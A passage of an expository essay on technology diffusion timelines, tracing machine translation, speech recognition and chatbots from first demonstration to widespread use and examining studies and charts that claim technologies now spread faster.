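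ALPAC found little demand for machine translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Translation programs therefore had to compete with plentiful and fairly cheap human translators.

The report ended most American government funding for about twenty years. Some of the long wait for useful translation was therefore due to a lack of funding, as with self-driving cars between 1995 and 2004, but this probably explains less than half of the wait. Georgetown had already lost its funding in 1963, a project in Texas continued until 1975, and research went on in Canada, France and Germany without producing good general translation.

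### METEO

The Canadian government had to publish weather forecasts in English and French, and its translators found the work so dull that few stayed longer than six months. One of them suggested that a computer might do it. In 1975 the government commissioned a system from the University of Montreal, where it had already paid for ten years of research. The system, METEO, went into regular use on 25 May 1977.

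Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, which made the task much easier. METEO also rejected any sentence that contained an unknown word or an ambiguous construction, and sent it to a human translator. Chandioux (1976), one of its developers, expected it to reject less than 20% of the text. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that it received about 11,000 words a day and translated about 80% of them without help, which was half of the office's total work. Translators began to stay at the office for years. The computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word.

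METEO succeeded where the American systems had failed partly because of this division of labour. Its translators had to deal only with the sentences it rejected, whereas an editor who corrects raw output has to check every sentence, including the good ones. The trade-off was that METEO could handle only a narrow range of text. By 1982 Thouin thought the system had reached a ceiling, and that extra work on rare sentences would not be worth the effort.

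### From rules to neural networks

Other organisations and customers accepted rougher translations. The US Air Force installed a Russian–English program called Systran in 1970. *Timeline of MT* (Hutchins, 2008) dates the first commercial programs for personal computers to 1981–82 and the first free online service, Babelfish, to 1997.

All these systems relied on rules and dictionaries that people had written. In 1988 a group at IBM proposed learning from existing translations instead. To translate a French sentence f, their program looks for the English sentence e that makes this product largest:

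P(e) × P(f | e)

The program estimates P(e), the probability that someone would write e in English, from large amounts of English text. It estimates P(f | e), the probability that a translator would turn e into f, from documents that exist in both languages. The first factor favours fluent sentences and the second favours accurate ones. The method needs no hand-written rules about word order, but it does need a great deal of text and computing power.

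Google had offered a translation service based on a commercial program since 2001, but the quality was poor and hardly improved. In 2003 it began work on a statistical system. According to Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), an early version needed 1,000 machines and 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences, or 40 machine-hours for each one. A year later the system took less than a second per sentence, and Google released it in 2006.

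The statistical system translated short phrases and joined them. A neural network can use the whole sentence to choose each word. Kyunghyun Cho told Communications of the ACM that academic teams with neural networks, including his own, matched Google's system at an annual translation contest in 2015. Google announced its own neural system in September 2016.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors than Google's older system, but that figure comes from quality ratings, not a count of errors. Bilingual people rated translations of single sentences from news sites and Wikipedia on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system's gain of about half a point closed 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. A separate team counted individual errors,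 and *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports 54% fewer with a neural system than with a phrase-based one.

### The usefulness threshold

A technology can improve steadily for decades while hardly anyone uses it, and then spread quickly once its errors become tolerable. Suppose a program gets each word right with probability a, and errors are independent. Then a ten-word sentence has no errors with probability a^10. About 0.1% of sentences are correct at 50% accuracy, 6% at 75%, and 60% at 95%. An engineer would see the step from 50% to 75% as the bigger improvement, but only the step from 75% to 95% makes much difference to a user.

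In 1952 a machine at Bell Laboratories could recognise spoken digits. In 1962 IBM showed one that recognised 16 words, and by 1976 a program from Carnegie Mellon University could recognise 1,011. Customers could buy dictation software in 1990, but they had to pause after every word. In 1996 IBM sold doctors a program that accepted continuous speech. Most people first encountered speech recognition on their phones, through Google's voice search in 2008 and Apple's Siri in 2011, almost sixty years after the first machine.

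Whether a machine translation is good enough depends on the user as well as the machine. The readers ALPAC considered needed to understand scientific papers, and they could get a human translation. Someone who finds a web page in Korean usually just wants the gist and won't pay a translator for it. Hutchins (2014) notes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that online users cared more about speed than quality. Translation that was useless to a physicist in 1966 could therefore be useful to a web user in 1997, mostly because it had become free and instant.

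Google's figures support this view more than the idea of a single jump in 2016. Google Translate had over 200 million monthly users in April 2012, and Google reported over 500 million in April 2016, just before it introduced the neural system. By April 2026 Google counted more than a billion. The number of users grew by about 26% a year before the change and about 7% a year after it. If the neural system had crossed a single threshold for most users, growth should have sped up.

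The number of users may miss part of the effect, since people may have started using the better translations for more important texts. The amount of text translated doesn't show whether they did. *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Schuster, Johnson and Thorat, 2016) reported that Google Translate was handling more than 140 billion words a day in November 2016. Google's 2026 figure of about a trillion words a month is only 33 billion a day. Google probably counts differently now, because a fall of three-quarters while the number of users doubled would be very strange.

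To predict when a technology will spread, a forecaster needs to estimate how good it must be for each use and how fast it is improving. The required quality is low for translating a menu and much higher for translating a contract. It is so high for driving that Waymo took 11 years to go from good test drives to a public service.

### Three start dates for ChatGPT

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced a new kind of neural network, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation. Earlier translation networks usually read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so developers can train it on far more text. OpenAI used transformers to build models that predict the next word of any text, then trained one to answer questions helpfully and released it as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

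This took 5, 56 or 79 years, depending on the start date.

| Start | Event | Years to ChatGPT | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts publish a mathematical model of a neuron | 79 | How long can a basic idea take to reach the public? |
| 1966 | Joseph Weizenbaum describes ELIZA, a program that converses in writing | 56 | How long does it take to get from a first demonstration to a product that many people find useful? |
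| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | 5 | How long does it take once the last major missing method exists? |

The 79-year interval is relevant to technologies for which scientists have a principle but no working machine. McCulloch and Pitts's neurons could not learn, and few computers existed to run them. The interval resembles the one between Becquerel's experiment and solar panels.

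The 56 years from ELIZA to ChatGPT are the interval most comparable to those in the earlier cases, which were also counted from first demonstrations. ELIZA looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. It had no information about the world, but it could hold a conversation. In 1972, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, researchers connected it to Parry, another chatbot, over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. ChatGPT uses none of ELIZA's methods, so the 56 years are a poor guide to how long it takes to develop a method that already works. The same caveat applies to the interval between Dickmanns's self-driving cars and Waymo's, because their programs also had little in common.

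People who argue that the time is getting shorter prefer the five-year figure. It is a reasonable estimate for a technology that lacks only engineering and money. But the transformer was one of many promising ideas in 2017, and people recognised it as the decisive one only after it had succeeded. A forecaster who counts five years from every promising paper will usually be disappointed. The transformer was also not a chatbot, so its five years are not comparable with the 33 years between Dickmanns's self-driving van and Waymo's service. The comparable interval for solar power, between Bell's silicon cell and the first licences in the 1950s, was one year.

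Translation is a fairer test of whether new methods now reach users sooner. The statistical method took 18 years from IBM's first article to Google's service, while the neural method took about two, counting from influential papers in 2014. This is a real acceleration, but by 2016 Google already had the data, the computers and 500 million users, and it could replace the old system without asking any of them to change what they did. Methods that need a new kind of product, rather than improving an existing service, usually can't spread that quickly.

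### How quickly people took up chatbots

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. These figures don't show how much each person uses the service or how ChatGPT's growth compares with that of earlier technologies.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, made that comparison by surveying a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In the first round, in August 2024, 39.4% had used it but only 10.6% had used it every day of the previous week, according to the St. Louis Fed, which published the work. The overall share reached 45% in late 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put it at 54.6% a year later.

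They measured each technology from its first mass-market product, which came out in 1981 for the personal computer (PC), 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. Overall, people took up generative AI faster than the PC or the internet, but at work it spread about as fast as the PC had.

These start dates are sensible for measuring how fast a technology spreads once it is on sale, but they affect the size of the gap. Writing tools based on an earlier OpenAI model were available in 2020, and hobbyists could buy small computers by 1976, when Microchess came out. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two, so counting AI from 2020 would narrow the gap to about a year.

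In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) go further and say that AI is spreading at an "unprecedented" speed. Anthropic sells AI, and some of their comparisons are uneven. They note that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023, whereas PCs took 20 years to get from early buyers to a majority of homes. But the 40% comes from a Gallup survey that includes even people who use AI only a few times a year, while a family had to buy a PC to be counted. Their claim is reasonable for overall use but doubtful for use at work. In July 2026 the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still said that generative AI was spreading about as fast as PCs did in the 1980s.

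Price explains much of the difference. An early PC cost thousands of dollars and did little until its owner had learned to use it. Trying a chatbot takes a minute and costs nothing, because the user already has a phone and an internet connection. Phones and internet connections took decades to spread, and the two years don't include that time. Popular charts of how fast households adopted each new product also leave out the time that the technologies it depended on took to spread.

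### From trying a chatbot to reorganising work

The share of people or firms that use AI falls as the definition gets stricter.

| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18–64, 2025 | Have used generative AI | 54.6% |
| US employees, July–September 2026 (Gallup) | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees, July–September 2026 (Gallup) | Use AI at work daily | 16% |
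| US businesses, late 2026 (Census Bureau) | Use AI | About 25% |
| Companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey | Report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

The last two rows come from different samples. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a Census figure of 17% for December 2025, while McKinsey's latest survey at that time gave 88%. The Census Bureau includes small businesses, but McKinsey surveys mostly large companies and asks whether they use AI in at least one part of the business. Even in McKinsey's sample, the share of companies reporting an effect on profit did not rise in 2026.

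An employee can start using a chatbot on their own, but a company that wants to save a lot of money with one has to decide which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. It may also have to give the software access to records stored in several incompatible systems. Appel and colleagues expect that some firms will need to do expensive work on their data before they can use AI for complex tasks.

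Surveys of workers also suggest that the software's capability is not the only limit on its use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers used generative AI, but usually fewer than half did. People doing similar work differed widely in how many tasks they used it for. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compared Europe and the United States, found that use depended closely on how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged it.

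The classic example of slow reorganisation is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, usually under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to place the machines along the shaft instead of in the order the work was done, and the whole system had to turn even when only one machine was needed.

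At first many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Ding and Dafoe note in *Engines of Power* (2021) that this saved very little energy. The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into lighter, single-storey buildings. But few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920.

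Giving every employee a chatbot and leaving their jobs unchanged is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the same layout. If the comparison holds, the large gains will come later, from firms that design their work around AI. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by people from the AI developer Google or its parent company, also says that putting a technology to use on a large scale takes decades.

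The comparison with electricity probably overstates the delay. A company can change its software much faster than its buildings, and AI agents can operate the programs it already has. AI may also help a company reorganise, which an electric motor could not do. The Census figure for firms using AI rose from 17% to about 25% in a year. But that figure includes firms that have only begun to use AI, and many factories in 1900 had begun to use electricity without yet reorganising around it.

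### The four dates

For translation, the task is to turn sentences from one language into another. For chatbots, it is to hold a written conversation, however poorly.

| Date | Machine translation | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1933 (patents for mechanical translators), or 1949 for computers (Warren Weaver) | 1950 (Alan Turing) |
| First demonstration | 1954 (Georgetown and IBM) | 1966 (ELIZA) |
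| Market introduction | 1981–82 (programs for personal computers) | 2001 (SmarterChild, on instant messaging), or 2022 for general use (ChatGPT) |
| Widespread use | About 2012 | Between 2024 and 2026 |

Google Translate's growth has slowed, so its latest number of users is a fair substitute for its peak. It had a fifth of that number in 2012. ChatGPT is still growing quickly, so its peak is unknown. It passed a fifth of its latest number, or 240 million users, in the second half of 2024 if it grew at a steady rate between OpenAI's announcements. If its peak will be everyone on the internet, about six billion people, it reached a fifth of that only in 2026.

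Translation programs took about 27 years to get from demonstration to market and another 30 to reach widespread use. Chatbots took 56 years to get from ELIZA to ChatGPT, but only two to four more to reach widespread use. The total time from first demonstration to widespread use is almost the same, at about 58 years for translation and 58 to 60 for chatbots.

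## Time from invention to widespread use in samples of past technologies

In the larger samples researchers have assembled, most technologies reached widespread use between 20 and 50 years after invention, sooner than translation programs and chatbots did. But even these samples are small, and the way researchers choose cases can make recent technologies seem to have spread faster than they did.

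### Thirteen successful technologies

Gross and colleagues searched two research databases for studies of how long innovations took, then followed up the references in those studies. They kept 13 technologies that had succeeded commercially and had enough data to date their development.

Gross and colleagues count from the first laboratory test of a prototype, not from earlier scientific discoveries. A consumer product enters the market when people can first buy it, and a type of power station when its first commercial unit supplies the grid. Researchers have no agreed definition of widespread use, and earlier studies had put it anywhere from 1% to 50% of the market. Gross and colleagues chose 20% of the peak number in use because they wanted a point at which a technology is common enough to affect carbon emissions but can still grow. They acknowledge that 15% or even 50% would also be defensible.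 For power stations, they use 20% of each technology's own peak capacity, since no single source is likely to supply all of a country's electricity.

| Technology (market) | Invention | Market introduction | Widespread use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | More than 24 |
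| Video recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas power (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
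| Solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median time from invention to widespread use is 32 years. The stages before and after market introduction each have a median of 18 years, but their lengths vary a lot between technologies. LCD televisions took 5 years to reach the market and another 15 to reach widespread use, while video recorders took 19 years and then 8.

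Electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years, against 27 for the other technologies, probably partly because power stations last for decades and their owners replace them slowly. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years, and those that created a new market took 35.5. Companies selling flat-screen televisions in the 1990s already had broadcasters and viewers, while the makers of the first televisions had to wait for them. But two of the four products that created new markets, cash machines and video recorders, took less than 30 years, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

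The car's 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues. Americans did not own a fifth of their 2014 total of 258 million household vehicles until 1954, when cars had been a normal part of American life for decades. The population roughly doubled between 1954 and 2014, and people became richer. If the threshold were a fifth of the 2014 number of cars per person, the United States would have passed it in the mid-1920s, about 40 years after the car's invention. The median for the whole sample would still be 32 years, because the car would remain in the slower half.

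Regulation accounts for part of the time gas power took to spread. Manufacturers sold large combined-cycle turbines in France and Japan in 1970, but European rules restricted the use of natural gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Once Britain could build these plants, they reached widespread use in five years.

### How much the result changes with the method

The same team published a draft in 2015 that covered 14 innovations. According to Gopalakrishnan (2017), in *It takes long from invention to commercialization*, the draft gave a mean of 39 years, with 29 for replacement products and 42 for products aimed at new markets. The final version's figure of 32 years is a median, so the two aren't directly comparable. The mean of the 13 totals in the final version is 36.5 years, 2.5 years less than the draft's mean.

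The rules for the end date changed more than that. *Innovation in energy*, a set of slides by Gross about the 14-innovation version, describes three rules. A new kind of product had to reach 20% of its peak, a replacement product had to overtake the one it replaced, and a way of generating electricity had to supply 20% of a country's electricity. Solar power supplied only about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2015, so it had not yet reached its end date there.

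The mean for electricity generation was 50 years under these rules and is 45 under the final version's single rule. The means for the other two groups changed by less than half a year. An overall figure of three to four decades therefore seems fairly stable, although the versions share most of their technologies, and a completely different sample might give a different result. The figure for electricity generation is less reliable because it is based on four cases and depends on the definition.

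### How long technologies stay in small markets

Bento and Wilson measured an earlier stage, the formative phase, for 16 energy technologies. By their chosen markers for its start and end, the phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil, to 85 years for stationary steam engines. With the earliest possible start and the latest possible end for each technology, the average rises to 75 years.

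Technologies that could readily replace an existing one had formative phases averaging 17 years, compared with 31 years for those that needed new infrastructure, institutions or habits. This difference fits the pattern in the sample of Gross and colleagues, but the steam engine accounts for most of it. Without the steam engine, the slower group averages about 20 years. Bento and Wilson also assigned technologies to the groups by judgement, and they call the result indicative only.

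War seems to have had a clearer effect, shortening the formative phase of some technologies. Catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power had formative phases of 4, 7 and 13 years. All three were large and complicated, which might have slowed them down, but around the Second World War military customers wanted them urgently and cared little about the price.

Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus found longer delays in a 2002 study of 30 products in the United States. Bento and Wilson report that these products took an average of 30 years to go from invention to the market, and another 14 before sales took off. Sales of consumer products usually take off when about 3% of potential buyers have the product, well before the 20% threshold. Even so, the 44 years to takeoff is longer than the 36.5-year mean to widespread use in the other sample. The two studies cover different products and may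 also date invention differently. If one study starts with an early patent and another with a working prototype, their totals can differ by decades.

### From research to invention

None of these samples measures how long research takes to produce an invention. Patents give some evidence, because American inventors must disclose earlier work relevant to their invention, including research papers. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined about 70,000 patent citations to papers from four leading conferences on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The papers were on average 10.5 years old when cited. Their median age rose from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. The age of papers cited in patents rose similarly across science as a whole, from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018.

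Some of the increase in the age of the papers that human-computer interaction patents cite comes from the field's youth. The study's papers date from 1980 onwards, so a 1989 patent could not cite one more than nine years old. The age of the newest paper each patent cites should be less affected, because researchers kept publishing new ones. That age also rose, from under 5 years in 1989 to about 10 in 2011, so part of the increase is probably real.

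A patent may still come long before a product. The conference paper on a multi-touch tablet that patents cite most often appeared in 1985, and multi-touch took 22 years to become a product. In 2018, the lag from paper to patent was under 6.3 years for patents that cited an inventor's own papers and over 14.6 years for the others. The difference could mean that ideas spread slowly from universities to companies, or that researchers mostly patent what they have just been working on.

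In medicine, people often quote 17 years as the time it takes research to reach patients. A 2011 review by Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant found 23 papers that measured such delays, but few were comparable because they used different start and end points. Better measurements are hard to get. *Medical Research*, from the Office of Health Economics in London, explains that for many treatments the dates of most steps are missing or too expensive to find, and that research often doesn't progress in a straight line. The study it describes, by Hanney and colleagues (2015), tested a simpler method on seven cases in heart disease and mental health. It found that companies, researchers, funders and regulators could all speed up parts of the process.

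### mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines had a fast final stage after decades of research. The vaccines carry instructions for making a viral protein, which the body produces and learns to recognise. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mice, and the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. In 1993 a French team used mRNA to produce an immune response to influenza in mice.

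The method was still far from practical because mRNA breaks down easily and can cause inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that changing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. Other researchers developed tiny particles of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, rabies, began in 2013.

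In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Moderna gave its mRNA vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain authorised another mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December. By the end of 2021, hundreds of millions of people had received an mRNA vaccine.

The vaccine reached the public 11 months after the sequence, but mRNA vaccines took 27 years from the 1993 experiment to reach the market and about another year to reach widespread use. The total of 28 years is close to the 32-year median in Gross and colleagues' sample.

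The final stage was fast partly because governments ordered doses and paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies also overlapped steps they would normally take in sequence, and the virus was so common that trials produced results within months. In *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, Nelles, Salihu and colleagues use mRNA as an example of governments speeding up both supply and demand. These conditions resemble the wartime demand for jet aircraft and nuclear power. A forecaster should therefore expect a similar pace only for a technology whose basic research is largely complete and whose buyers will pay almost any price to get it quickly.

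### The technologies that are missing

Leaving out failures, as Gross and colleagues did, can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose half of all inventions eventually come into widespread use, and those that do take a median of 32 years. After 32 years, only a quarter of all inventions will be in widespread use, but a forecaster who overlooks the failures would expect half.

Failures are also hard to tell apart from slow successes. An American inventor patented an electric bicycle in 1897, but according to Bento and Wilson, electric bicycles did not reach 2.5% of their potential users in China, their first large market, until 2005. A list of failed inventions compiled in 1960 could reasonably have included them.

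Leaving out technologies that are not yet widely used mainly distorts the recent part of a sample. Suppose each technology is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 50 years to reach widespread use, regardless of when it was invented. In 2026, a researcher who looks only at technologies already in widespread use would find the following.

| Year of invention | Years available by 2026 | Durations of finished cases | Average |
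|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 10, 30 and 50 | 30 |
| 1990 | 36 | 10 and 30 | 20 |
| 2010 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

The average falls by two-thirds, even though technologies invented in 2010 take just as long to reach widespread use as those invented in 1960. Cao and colleagues found this bias in real data. Among papers cited by patents, the first patent citation came an average of 7.5 years after publication. The average rose to 10.4 years when they used only papers published before 2000, which had had more time to be cited.

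Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they deal with it through survival analysis. Instead of averaging the finished cases, they look at each point when a case finishes and calculate what share of the cases still under observation finished then. The estimated share still unfinished after t years is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

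The Kaplan–Meier estimate has one bracket for each of those points up to year t. In each bracket, d is the number of cases that finish at that point, and n is the number that researchers were still observing just before it.

Suppose the example has nine technologies, three from each year of invention. Three of the nine reach widespread use at 10 years, leaving two-thirds that have not. The two slower technologies from 2010 leave the calculation at 16 years, because nobody knows what will happen to them after 2026. Four technologies are still under observation at 30 years, and two of them reach widespread use then, which halves the remaining share to one-third. The slowest technology from 1990 leaves the calculation at 36 years, and the last one, from 1960, reaches widespread use at 50. The estimate is therefore that a third of the technologies take 10 years, a third take 30 and a third take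 50. The average is 30 years, which is correct.

The average for the six finished cases alone is 23 years. It is also 23 if each unfinished case is included at the time it has taken so far, which is how Gross and colleagues treated LED lights. Analysing their 13 technologies with the Kaplan–Meier method instead raises the median from 32 years to 39. This increase is sensitive to small changes in the sample. An estimated 51% of technologies are still unfinished after 32 years, so adding one more fast technology would bring the median back to 32.

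The method works only if cases leave the calculation for reasons unrelated to their speed. If researchers stop tracking technologies that seem to be going nowhere, the estimate will still be too short. The method also can't correct for failures missing from the sample.

Survival analysis can also estimate why some technologies are faster. Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018), in *Time to get ready*, applied it to the formative phases of 15 energy technologies, using this model:

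h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the rate at which technologies still in the formative phase leave it in year t, x is a characteristic such as price, β measures the effect of x, and h₀(t) is the rate when x is zero. If x is 1 for ready substitutes and 0 for other technologies, a β of 0.7 would mean ready substitutes leave the formative phase at about twice the rate of the others. Bento and colleagues found that being a ready substitute had a stronger effect than price or installed capacity. This supports the earlier comparison of averages, but the two analyses used largely the same technologies.

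### Whether newer technologies were faster

Gross's slides refer to "some evidence of innovation speed increasing through time". Gross and colleagues are more cautious in the 2018 article, where they write that newer products seem to have developed and spread faster, but that confirming this would take a larger sample, spread more evenly over time. They also warn that their 20% rule favours newer products, because many of these have yet to reach their peak.

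The average time to widespread use appears to fall sharply in their sample, from 46 years for the seven technologies invented by 1957 to 26 years for the six invented since 1964, if LED lights are counted as taking 24 years. But all four ways of generating electricity are in the older group. Without them, that group contains only the car, the cathode-ray television and the video recorder, which are too few to give a reliable average.

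The cut-off date also limits how long a newer technology can appear to take. The data end around 2016, so the LCD television, invented in 1988, could count as finished only if it took 28 years or less. A technology invented after 1972 that took 44 years, as the cathode-ray television did, would not count as finished.

Bento and Wilson found no clear trend in their 16 formative phases, and the earlier studies they cite disagree with each other. Some found no change for consumer products, while another found that sales took off sooner for products introduced after the Second World War. To settle the question, researchers would need to list inventions from several periods before knowing which would succeed, then compare the share from each period that reached widespread use within, say, 20 years. Unlike these samples, that comparison would count failures and give every invention the same amount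 of time.

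## The claim that households adopt new products ever faster

The best-known evidence that technologies now arrive faster is a chart of product adoption in American homes. The lines for newer products tend to be steeper, in a set that includes the telephone, the refrigerator and the mobile phone. The data are fairly accurate, and later research confirms that household goods spread faster in 1980 than in the 1940s. But each line starts when people begin to buy the product, so the chart leaves out the decades of development before that.

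### The history of the claim

The claim is older than the chart. Toffler (1970) argued in *Future Shock*, a book about the strain of rapid change, that the time from an idea to its practical application, and from there to its spread through society, had shrunk. Frank Lynn had studied twenty major innovations, including antibiotics and frozen food, and found that the average time from scientific discovery to useful technology had fallen by more than 60% since the start of the twentieth century. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute had found that electrical appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television, took an average of eight.

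Both comparisons favour recent products, because in 1970 the slow ones had not yet completed the wait being measured. A 34-year wait that began in 1939, for example, would have lasted until 1973. The older appliances also had to sell through the Depression and a war in which American factories stopped making most of them. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, 56 years after the first chatbot, ELIZA, although Toffler thought in 1970 that long delays between idea and application had become "almost unthinkable".

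The economist W. Michael Cox and the writer Richard Alm published the chart in *Time Well Spent* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1997). It plotted the percentage of households that had each of 15 products, from 1900 onwards. They were writing about living standards, and argued that the real price of a product is the number of hours an average worker needs to earn it, and that this price had fallen for almost everything. Their New York Times article *You Are What You Spend* (Cox and Alm, 2008) used a newer version of the chart to argue that rich and poor Americans differed less in what they consumed than in what they earned. The article did not discuss acceleration, but the chart was titled "Consumption spreads faster today".

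The futurist Ray Kurzweil used adoption times to make forecasts. He counted the years until a quarter of Americans used a technology, about half a century for the telephone and only a few years for the web. In a reply to a critic, printed in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kurzweil conceded that another of his charts showed only past acceleration and could not be extended, but he offered the adoption times as a trend that could be. The Economist redrew his data in 2014, and DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, presented the result to Pew Research Center readers as a trend of "ever-more-rapid adoption". Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue until human and machine intelligence merge around 2045.

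In *The Pace of Technology Adoption is Speeding Up* (Harvard Business Review, 2013), the business professor Rita McGrath used Cox and Alm's chart to address whether adoption was speeding up "across the board", and wrote that "the answer seems to be yes". The article credited the chart to its graphic designer, gave no source for the data and did not test the trend statistically.

### The telephone and the mobile phone

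McGrath's main example is still the best argument for acceleration. The telephone, invented in 1876, took decades to reach half of American homes and did not reach 80% until the 1960s, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). McGrath wrote that mobile phones reached half of homes in "five years or less".

That figure is wrong. The Dallas report lists nearly 55 million mobile subscribers in 1997, 13 years after Motorola's first handheld model went on sale. The country had about 100 million households, so at most about 55% of homes had a mobile phone, even if no two subscribers lived together. But the telephone took far longer than 13 years to reach that share. McGrath also reports that smartphones reached 40% in ten years, counting from 2002, while the telephone took 39 years to reach that level after its slow start. Counting from 1994, when IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email,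 would still give only 18 years for smartphones.

Falling prices help to explain the difference, since a product should spread sooner if households can afford it sooner. An early colour television cost the equivalent of 562 hours of factory wages in 1954 and 174 hours in 1971, a fall of about 7% a year. The price of a video cassette recorder (VCR) fell from 365 hours to 30 between 1972 and 1990, or about 13% a year, and that of a mobile phone fell from 456 hours to 9 in thirteen years, or about 26% a year. These rates are rough because they are based on the prices of single models.

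Jerry Neumann, an investor who writes about innovation, thinks the telephone and the mobile phone are too different to compare. In *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), he points out that the first telephone owners had hardly anyone to call, whereas the first mobile phone owners could call everyone with a telephone. People also already knew why they might want a mobile phone. *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* says the telephone spread slowly because companies had to run a wire to each home, while radio spread fast because it needed no wires. A fairer comparison would match the mobile phone with an older product that also built on an existing network.

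### Newer products that spread slowly

Neumann also compares three products that brought news and entertainment into the home. If adoption had sped up for all products, the personal computer (PC) should have spread fastest.

| Product | From 10% to 25% of US homes | From 25% to 75% of US homes |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| PC | 9 years | 15 years |

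The PC took more than twice as long as television over the first stretch and three times as long over the second. Neumann attributes this mainly to the PC's complexity. A family could bring a radio home and listen to it that evening, but in 1981 few people knew what to do with a computer. Three products are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but the PC's slower spread disproves the claim that each new product spreads faster than the last.

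*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares electricity and information technology more broadly. It dates the start of each from when it reached about 1% of its possible use in the typical industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Measured from those dates, American households adopted the PC about as fast as they had adopted electricity. Nearly 70% of homes had electric power by 1929, 35 years after its start date.

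The start dates matter too. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, 12 years before Jovanovic and Rousseau's start date for electricity, and a large computer predicted the result of the 1952 presidential election, 19 years before their start date for computers. Using these earlier dates would make the computer look slower compared with electricity. Starting from the 1980s, when affordable PCs arrived, would make it look faster, though households adopting electricity also had to wait for affordable appliances.

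Firms adopted computers more slowly than they had adopted electricity. Growth in factories' use of electric power sped up for 11 years, until about 1905, while growth in computers' share of business equipment and buildings sped up for 26 years, until about 1997. The gap is approximate because Jovanovic and Rousseau had to measure electricity as a share of horsepower and computers as a share of capital. They find the slow spread of computers puzzling, because computer prices fell about 10,000-fold relative to other prices, compared with about tenfold for electricity. One explanation is that people had to learn how to use a computer. Another is that rapidly falling prices give buyers a reason to wait, which would mean that cheaper technology does not always spread faster.

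### Waves of technology

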